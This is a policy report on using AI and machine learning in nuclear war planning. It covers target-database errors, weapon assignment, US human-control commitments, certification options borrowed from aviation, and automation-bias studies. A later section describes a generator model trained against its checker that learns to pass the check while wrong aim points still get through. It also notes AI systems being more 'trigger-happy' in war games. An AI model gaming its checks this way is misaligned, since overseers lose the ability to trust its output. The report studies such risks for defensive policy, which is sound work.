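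Even good software can add many errors to a database when it searches for something rare. Suppose it examines images of 100,000 buildings, of which 100 are garages for mobile missile launchers. It finds 95 of the garages and wrongly marks 1 per cent of the other buildings, or 999, so fewer than 9 per cent of its marks are right. Analysts then check every mark, accepting all 95 real garages and 5 per cent of the false ones, or about 50. About a third of the new records are wrong, although the software was right about 99 per cent of the buildings.

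These figures are invented, and people searching 100,000 images by eye would also make mistakes and probably miss many of the garages. But the example shows why the software's accuracy rate is a poor guide to the quality of the target list. That quality also depends on how rare the targets are and how well the analysts check.

The same technology looks better when it checks existing records. Suppose 10,000 sites are on file and 100 have changed their use, as the school at Minab had. Software compares new images with old ones, detects 80 of the changes and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the unchanged sites. Reviewers then have 575 records to examine instead of 10,000. If they examine them properly, 20 outdated records remain instead of 100. A false alarm takes up some of an analyst's time, which is less harmful than wrongly identifying a site as a garage and making it a possible target.

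This benefit depends on people acting on the alarms, which commanders reportedly did not always do before the Minab strike. It also depends on reviewers not taking the lack of an alarm as evidence that a site is unchanged. In the example, the 20 sites that the software missed look the same to an analyst as unchanged sites, and an analyst who trusts the software may never open their files again.

### What AI could add to weapon assignment

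Matching weapons with targets looks like a natural task for AI, but it is largely a problem in mathematics that computers have worked on for decades. The planner wants to make the following sum as large as possible:

expected damage = the sum, over all targets, of value × probability that at least one weapon succeeds

Take two targets of equal value and two weapons, with these chances of success:

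| | Airfield | Command post |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Weapon B | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Assigning the best single match first can miss the best overall plan. If weapon A goes to the airfield and weapon B to the command post, the expected damage is 0.90 + 0.30 = 1.20 targets. Swapping the weapons gives 0.80 + 0.70 = 1.50. A reviewer could confirm in seconds that the first plan scores 1.20 without noticing that a better one exists.

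The number of ways to assign weapons to targets grows from four for two weapons and two targets to about 10²⁶ for twenty of each, which is too many for any computer to try. Established methods search without trying every assignment, and they can often also calculate how far an answer could be from the best possible one. A machine learning program might find good assignments faster, which would help if targets were moving. It would not normally show how far its answer could be from the best, but planners could run an older method alongside it to find out.

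A bad assignment of this kind wastes weapons or leaves a target standing, but it does not send a warhead to the wrong place, because the program chooses among aim points that people have already approved. An ordinary program could also check the result for broken rules, such as a missile assigned beyond its range or two warheads arriving too close together.

The formula takes the values of the targets as given, and newer AI could change planning the most by helping to set those values. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, could read the written guidance and propose which installations an attack should cover. STRATCOM has not publicly proposed this. People have always done this work, and their interpretation of the guidance has strongly affected the choice of targets. In the 1980s, for example, the planners read an instruction to defeat a tank army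 as a reason to attack a mine. A language model could make the same inference and write a fluent justification for it.

AI might also have helped expose the excess that Franklin Miller's team found. A program that sorted thousands of entries by purpose and flagged five that were meant to defeat the same army would have saved the team much reading, though people would still have had to decide whether five was too many.

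### What the promises of human control cover

The United States has made several public commitments to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The commitments differ in what people must control, and none explicitly mentions planning.

| Commitment | What people must control | Does it cover planning? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the President's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Possibly, through "informing" |
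| US–China statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 | The execution of the President's decisions on nuclear use, among other safeguards | Not expressly |

The posture review, a statement of the Biden administration's nuclear policy, has the broadest wording. It promises to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the President's decisions to start or end nuclear use. Cotton repeated the sentence in his testimony of March 2025, so STRATCOM still regarded it as policy two months into the Trump administration.

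The word "informing" can be read to include or exclude planning. A narrow reading covers what happens once a crisis has begun, such as confirming that missiles are on their way. A wider reading covers preparing the options, because the President chooses among them and hears an estimate of what each would achieve. The wider reading seems more natural for an option that STRATCOM prepares during a crisis than for one aim point among thousands that a program proposed two years earlier.

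Even on the wider reading, the promise to keep a human in the loop does not define what that person must know or do. An officer who approved 200 pairings of weapon and target in an hour would satisfy it, but would have an average of 18 seconds for each, hardly enough to notice that one of the targets was now a school.

The statement with China is narrower. According to the White House, President Biden and President Xi affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A country could let software write its entire target list and still comply, as long as a person gave the order. Scharre and Depp call China's agreement a valuable first step. The introduction to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with the former officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, describes it as "only the starting point".

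The promise may have had to be narrow for the two governments to agree on it. Neither government is likely to discuss how it selects nuclear targets, and neither could easily verify what software the other's planners use. They can't verify a promise about the final decision either, but both have their own reasons to keep it.

Congress took a third approach in the defence act, declaring that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The act mentions how weapon systems function, how forces confirm that an order is genuine, and the principle that people must act to carry out the President's decisions. The more natural reading is that it protects the weapon and the order rather than the plan, although one could argue that a missile with a wrong target is not functioning properly. The Air Force's own rules mostly treat the weapon and the plan as separate.

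### The arguments over AI in nuclear planning

Supporters of AI in nuclear work usually accept that AI should not make launch decisions. *AI in the nuclear fight?* (Peters, 2026) argues that AI could help people "understand escalation pathways", the ways one side's action might provoke the other's. It also says that responsible countries cannot leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to a computer. On this view, AI belongs in analysis and planning because people still make the decision afterwards.

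There are good reasons for this view. STRATCOM has to plan against several nuclear adversaries at once, and its staff have limited time to read what the intelligence agencies send them. A planner who finds the relevant report in a minute instead of a day has more time to think about it. It would also be unfair to compare AI with planners who never make mistakes, because people working without AI put a mine on the target list, and others mistook the Chinese embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav supply agency.

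It is especially hard, however, to show that the software can predict escalation. Developers can test a program for reading satellite images on thousands of buildings whose use is known. They have no comparable record of nuclear crises, and none of those crises has led to a nuclear exchange. War games can provide examples, but only of how players behave in a game. The ChinaTalk introduction describes AI systems as more "trigger-happy" than people in simulated wars. That is a reason for caution about a tool that recommends how to respond to an attack, but it matters much less for a tool that looks for outdated records.

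Critics often warn of a machine that controls launches. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, published in June 2026, warns that the country is hurtling towards a future like the one in *WarGames*. Cotton had rejected that comparison twice in 2024, and nothing in the public record suggests that STRATCOM wants a machine to control launches. His rejection is less reassuring about planning, because a planning tool could contribute to a catastrophe without controlling anything if people who were fully in charge acted on its output.

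The two sides disagree more seriously about time. Supporters expect faster tools to leave people more time to think, and Cotton spoke in his testimony of giving the President more "decision space". Vaddi and McGuire discuss the opposite possibility, that decision support will make escalation faster and harder to understand. The same tool could have either effect. Suppose a staff has eight hours to review strike options and used to prepare four, which allowed two hours for each. If AI lets the staff prepare 40 and it submits them all, it has 12 minutes for each. If it still submits four and uses the time it saved for checking, the review improves.

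Commanders would decide which of these happens, and a crisis would probably push them towards more options. GovCIO Media reports that Correll told the Tampa audience the United States must turn more of its demonstrations into capabilities "a commander refuses to deploy without". That is a sensible test of usefulness for most equipment, but for a planning tool it is also a warning sign, because a staff that cannot work without the tool will find it hard to notice when the tool is wrong.

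Outside research on these questions is still early. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a nonprofit that studies AI in NC3, sent staff to STRATCOM's symposium in 2026. *IST at STRATCOM* (Cortino 2026) describes the findings they discussed there as "emerging". STRATCOM has not published an error rate for any AI tool on a nuclear planning task, so neither side can yet cite a measurement of what they disagree about.

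## Should planning tools be certified like weapon software?

Nobody has published how often planning tools go wrong, but the Air Force and STRATCOM still have to decide how strictly to examine them. They have at least four options:

- certify only the programs that check data
- certify the programs that generate the data as well
- set the scrutiny of each tool by what later checks would catch, as civil aviation does
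- keep machine learning out of any step whose output goes into a weapon, but allow it in analysis

No official body appears to have argued for any of these as a general policy for nuclear planning. Each extends an existing practice or opinion, and this report constructs the full versions below for comparison.

### One wrong aim point

To compare the policies, suppose the intelligence record correctly lists the latitude of the bunker from the earlier example as 52.31 degrees north. The planners use a neural network, trained on satellite images and past plans, to generate proposed aim points. For this bunker it outputs 52.37, the latitude of a waterworks with a similar roof in a town almost seven kilometres away.

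The proposal looks fine because the coordinates have the right number of digits, the point is within the missile's range, and no other warhead arrives too close. A planner approves it along with 200 others, and the later programs convert it accurately into mission data.

The existing rules might not catch wrong target coordinates. Air Force Global Strike Command names no certified program that verifies Minuteman target cases. When the discs reach a missile base, the custodians verify each one by checking that the base's system can read and load it. A disc with the wrong coordinates, such as those of a waterworks, would pass this check.

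### Certifying only the checkers

For the launch site database, the command already certifies the program that verifies the data but not the program that builds them. The general policy would extend this approach to every planning tool whose output reaches a weapon.

Developers could then rewrite a generator every month, or even replace it with a neural network, without asking for another review.

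Aim points are harder to check than launcher positions because planners sometimes deliberately offset an aim point from its target. A checker therefore can't simply require the aim point to match the target's recorded position.

A certified program could instead use the final coordinates to recalculate the damage expectancy at the bunker. A weapon exploding almost seven kilometres from a hardened bunker would have practically no chance of doing the required damage. If the required damage expectancy were 90 per cent, the program would reject the aim point before anyone loaded it. This check would require one more certified program and an accurate record of the bunker.

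This test would miss some errors. An aim point 800 metres off might destroy a hospital as well as the bunker, and the checker would pass that aim point unless it also estimated civilian harm. If the network had also supplied the intelligence record, the aim point would match the record even though both were wrong.

### Certifying the generators too

The command's rule, read literally, already requires this, but the command doesn't apply it to every generator, and nobody seems to have publicly urged the command to do so.

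There is a good case for certifying planning tools like weapon software. A checker finds only the kinds of error that its designers thought of, while a reviewer who reads the generator's code can find a fault before it causes any errors. Such a review should have found the wrong units that led to the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter. An uncertified generator is also not searched for sabotage, as it would be in a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA), the Air Force's strictest review.

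The gain from certification may still be small where a good checker exists, because most of the remaining errors may then come from the source data, as in the invented Minuteman figures.

Neural networks create a bigger difficulty, because reviewers can't read one as they read ordinary code. They could test it instead, but rare errors need very large tests. If a tool is wrong once in 10,000 cases, the chance that it passes n independent tests without an error is

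0.9999ⁿ

This falls to 5 per cent only after about 30,000 tests. Each test needs a target for which somebody has already established an acceptable aim point. Even a plan with 12,000 targets, about as many as in 1991, would supply fewer than half of the tests. Retraining the network changes its weights, so the reviewers would have to start again.

A network that passed could still propose the waterworks. The planner might even look less carefully at a proposal from a certified tool.

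A supporter of this policy can accept all this and say that the network should fail certification, because a program shouldn't choose aim points if reviewers can't establish how it chooses them. Keeping the network out of service would prevent the wrong aim point, but the Air Force would also lose the network's correct proposals, including any that would have prevented a tired planner's mistake.

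### Matching scrutiny to later checks

Civil aviation doesn't treat all software tools alike. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises two standards that are useful here, DO-330 for software tools and DO-200B for aeronautical data. The American standards body RTCA publishes both, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes equivalents.

#### DO-330 and software tools

DO-330 sets out how to "qualify" a tool, which means gaining assurance that the tool neither introduces errors nor hides them. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an informational paper from a user group of the two standards bodies, explains that a tool needs qualification if it replaces, shortens or automates a required step, unless somebody verifies its output independently of the tool. Aviation projects usually leave even the compiler unqualified, because later tests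 of the finished software verify the compiler's output.

Where qualification is necessary, the level depends on what the tool could do wrong and how critical the aircraft software is. The levels run from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) gives these combinations, with software level A the most critical:

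| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the aircraft software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, where its result also justifies dropping other checks | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, with the other checks still in place | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A TQL-1 tool must meet 76 objectives. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's example of such a tool is a program that turns diagrams into level A source code that nobody reviews against the diagrams. A TQL-5 tool must meet 14 objectives and needs no evidence of how its developers built it. Most tools that need qualification are TQL-5, the lowest level.

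According to AdaCore, a software company, fields outside aviation can adopt DO-330 but must define their own criteria for when a tool needs qualification and at what level. For nuclear planning, the natural criterion would be what happens after the tool gives a wrong answer. Someone would have to identify the later check that would catch the error and the independent information that check would use.

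A program that searches for outdated target records can at worst miss some, so it would need little scrutiny as long as the ordinary reviews continued. A program that converts aim points into guidance values would need the most scrutiny if nothing later verified the result. The neural network that proposed the waterworks would need no qualification if somebody independently verified every aim point. Otherwise, it would need the highest level of qualification, which it would almost certainly fail to meet.

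Nuclear planners should be stricter than the table about the last checker before the weapon. In aviation a checker never needs more than TQL-4, even for the most critical software. That may be reasonable when engineers can later test the finished software, but nobody can test a nuclear target case by flying a missile to the target.

#### DO-200B and data

DO-200B covers the data themselves, such as navigation databases and maps of terrain and obstacles, from their origin to their use in the aircraft. The FAA's *Acceptance of Aeronautical Data Processes and Associated Databases* (2016) describes how the agency examines a supplier's process instead of making the supplier prove that every entry in a vast database is correct. The supplier must define how accurate, current and traceable the data have to be, with more checking where an error would be more dangerous. It must also audit itself at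 least once a year.

Aircraft had used navigation databases since the 1970s, but the FAA had no means of overseeing them until 2005. Regulators can evidently pay close attention to aircraft for decades before turning to the data the aircraft use.

DO-200B has a rule that would help catch the wrong aim point. If the agency doesn't recognise a data source as authoritative, the supplier must verify and validate the data before delivery. This rule would presumably apply to a neural network's proposal, so somebody would have to compare the waterworks with the record of the bunker.

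Suppliers must also make it possible to tell which data fall short of the standard's assurance levels. The CIA's package on the Belgrade target had no marking to show this.

The weak point is that the FAA does not require recipients to validate data from an authoritative source or a supplier it has accepted, though it recommends checking wherever possible. If nuclear planners treated the Defense Intelligence Agency's records this way, a record as outdated as the one reported for the Minab school could pass without anyone breaking a rule.

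EUROCAE has since revised its version of the standard as *ED-76B* (2024), which EUROCAE (2025) pairs with a new American edition, DO-200C. The FAA (2025) was planning a new edition of its own guidance, so some of these details may change.

#### Relying on a later check

A rule that gives tools less scrutiny when their output will be checked later fails if people are wrong about the later checks, as they were before the 1999 Titan launch. A planning office could make the same mistake, and would have an incentive to, because its tool is easier to approve if a later check is promised.

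The office should have to demonstrate how well its check catches wrong aim points. Examiners could put 100 wrong aim points among several thousand correct ones in a trial database and count how many the check finds. If it finds only 60, the tool needs more scrutiny or the check needs improvement. The trial won't show how well the check catches kinds of error the examiners didn't think of.

The Department of the Air Force already exempts some software that controls facility equipment from its safety criteria if the software's failure could not harm nuclear surety and other features of the system protect against that failure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes something similar for AI in nuclear command and control, and calls on STRATCOM and four other government bodies to act.

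At 15 minutes each, verifying 3,000 aim points would take 750 hours, or about four weeks for five people. A certified checker could do most of this faster, so in practice a policy of verifying every aim point often leads back to certifying the checker. Unlike a policy of only certifying the checker, it also covers what to do when there is no checker.

### Keeping machine learning out of loaded data

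A simpler rule would allow machine learning in analysis but not in any step whose output is loaded into a weapon. In a similar spirit, Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, argues for safeguards that ensure AI supports human judgement instead of replacing it, though she writes mainly about early warning and doesn't propose this rule. The Air Force's demand for readable code has nearly the same effect on certified software.

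The rule is easy to state and fairly easy to audit, since an inspector only has to check whether a program contains a trained model. It also keeps much of the benefit of AI, because planners could still use it to search reports, compare satellite images and find records that need review. A person would have to act on the result before it could affect a weapon.

However, a number can pass from analysis software into a weapon's targeting data even if the software is kept separate. Suppose the network counts as analysis and displays 52.37 on a screen. If the planner agrees and types 52.37 into the planning system, the network's output will determine where the warhead goes, even though no machine learning program has produced a file for the missile. The exemption for aircraft planning software has the same flaw.

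The rule would work better if it applied to the coordinates instead of the program. The network could flag a bunker, but the planner would have to take its coordinates from the surveyed record. In the example, the planner would enter the correct latitude, 52.31, from the file and might also notice that the network had marked a different building.

This adds some time for every target and gives up much of the speed that makes the network attractive. It also doesn't address conventional errors, such as the wrong constant that a person typed into the Titan's flight tape.

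The table shows what each policy would do with the waterworks.

| Policy | Where it stops the error | What could let the error through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify only the checkers | At the check before loading | A checker that tests only format and range | A certified checker and an independent record |
| Certify the generators too | Before the network enters service | Approval based on too few tests | Loss of the network, and slower changes to other generators |
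| Match scrutiny to later checks | At the verification of each aim point | A later check that is weaker than people believe | Verification of every aim point, and trials of the check |
| Keep machine learning out of loaded data | When the planner takes the coordinates from the record | A planner who copies the network's coordinates | Extra work on every target |

### Do people catch a machine's errors?

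Several of these policies depend on a person noticing a wrong answer. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of looking for other evidence. Psychologists have measured it in other kinds of work, though apparently not in nuclear planning.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had 80 students perform a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students with it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although reliable instruments contradicted it.

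Experience makes people less likely to follow a computer's mistakes, but only to a degree. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82 and 46 per cent.

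In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military identification task. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short training course could therefore make planners trust AI more without helping them spot errors.

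Skitka and colleagues found in another flight simulation (*Automation Bias and Errors*, 2000) that crews of two were as likely as individuals to follow wrong advice. Two-person control may therefore add little protection when both people are looking at the same screen. Training about automation bias did reduce the error in the simulation.

None of these people was a trained targeting officer with weeks to examine a plan, so the percentages do not apply directly to war planning. But they do show how wrong an assumption about human checking could be. Suppose a tool proposes 10,000 aim points and 100 are wrong. If planners catch 95 per cent of the errors, five remain, but if they catch only 35 per cent, as the students did when given wrong advice, 65 remain.

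These results show that an office shouldn't count a person's approval as an independent check if that person has already seen the tool's answer. They don't show that planners would do better without the tool, because planners working alone would also make errors. To get an independent check, the office could ask the planner to choose an aim point before seeing the tool's, then compare the two. The comparison would expose the waterworks immediately, but the planner would have to do the work the tool was supposed to save. Doing this for a random sample of targets would take less work and would at least give the office an error rate.

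### Do the generator and the checker fail independently?

Certifying only the checkers works best if the generator's errors are unrelated to the flaws in the checker. Two conventional programs can share a mistake if the same team wrote both. Machine learning adds another problem, because a model optimised against a test can learn to pass it without doing the task.

Some invented figures show why this would be hard to notice. Out of 10,000 aim points, a generator gets 100 wrong, and the checker catches all but one of them. The developers then train the generator to produce aim points that the checker accepts. Afterwards the generator gets only five wrong, but the checker misses four of them.

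| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong aim points | 100 | 5 |
| Caught by the checker | 99 | 1 |
| Missed by the checker | 1 | 4 |

The tool now makes a twentieth as many errors, but four times as many wrong aim points reach the weapons, even though the checker's certification is as valid as before. The office would see rejections fall from 99 to one and conclude that the tool had improved enormously.

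Staff could produce a milder version of this without training anything. If they rerun the tool whenever the checker rejects a proposal, any errors left in the accepted proposal will be ones the checker can't detect.

The Air Force's existing rules partly address this problem by requiring independent reviewers to keep their test methods from the developer. Keeping a checker's tests secret would also help, but this is harder when the program is in daily use, because every acceptance or rejection reveals a little about the tests. The office could reserve a second checker, based on different information, for occasional audits. If the second checker rejected many aim points that the first had accepted, the office would know that the first had become unreliable.

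### What certification costs

Certification takes money and expert time, and the Air Force doesn't publish a typical price or duration for an NSCCA. Some of the work need not delay a new program, because an independent contractor does the analysis while the developer is still writing the software. But a program that fails certification is delayed, because Air Force Global Strike Command must decide whether to continue with it, and the plan for correcting it must allow for the time and cost of another NSCCA.

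The same delay can keep a known error in use. Suppose planners discover that a certified generator misplaces aim points for targets near the boundary between two map sheets. The developers need a week to fix the error, and the review takes six months. During that time, the office can keep using the faulty program, use an unreviewed correction, or do the work by hand.

Waiting for a correction to be reviewed can be at least as safe as using it immediately. Planners who know that the fault affects only targets near a boundary can check those by hand, so the delay adds work but little risk. An unreviewed correction might contain a new fault that nobody knows about. Waiting is much worse if the planners can't tell which targets the fault affects, because they would then have to check every target or accept the errors.

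Civil aviation reduces the delay in two ways. When a developer changes a qualified tool, it analyses what the change affects and reverifies or requalifies the tool accordingly, as the FAA describes. Aviation also handles changes to data separately from changes to software. Once the FAA has accepted a supplier's process, the supplier can update the data on aircraft without a new design approval each time. If the supplier learns of a confirmed error that could affect safety, it must report the error within 72 hours.

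Nuclear planning would benefit from a similar separation, in which the certified checker changes slowly but target records can be corrected quickly. The command describes Minuteman's execution plan database as annual, but a bunker can become a refugee shelter at any time of year. The command can already send targeting changes to Minuteman launch centres electronically, so a corrected target need not wait for the next disc. A rule that required a new software review for every corrected record would be much worse than the present arrangement.

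Certification also takes up the time of the limited number of people who can do an NSCCA. Reviewers who spend a year on a generator whose errors a good checker would catch can't spend that year on the checker for target cases, if there is one. Certifying everything could therefore leave the most important programs less thoroughly reviewed, unless the Air Force also trained more reviewers.
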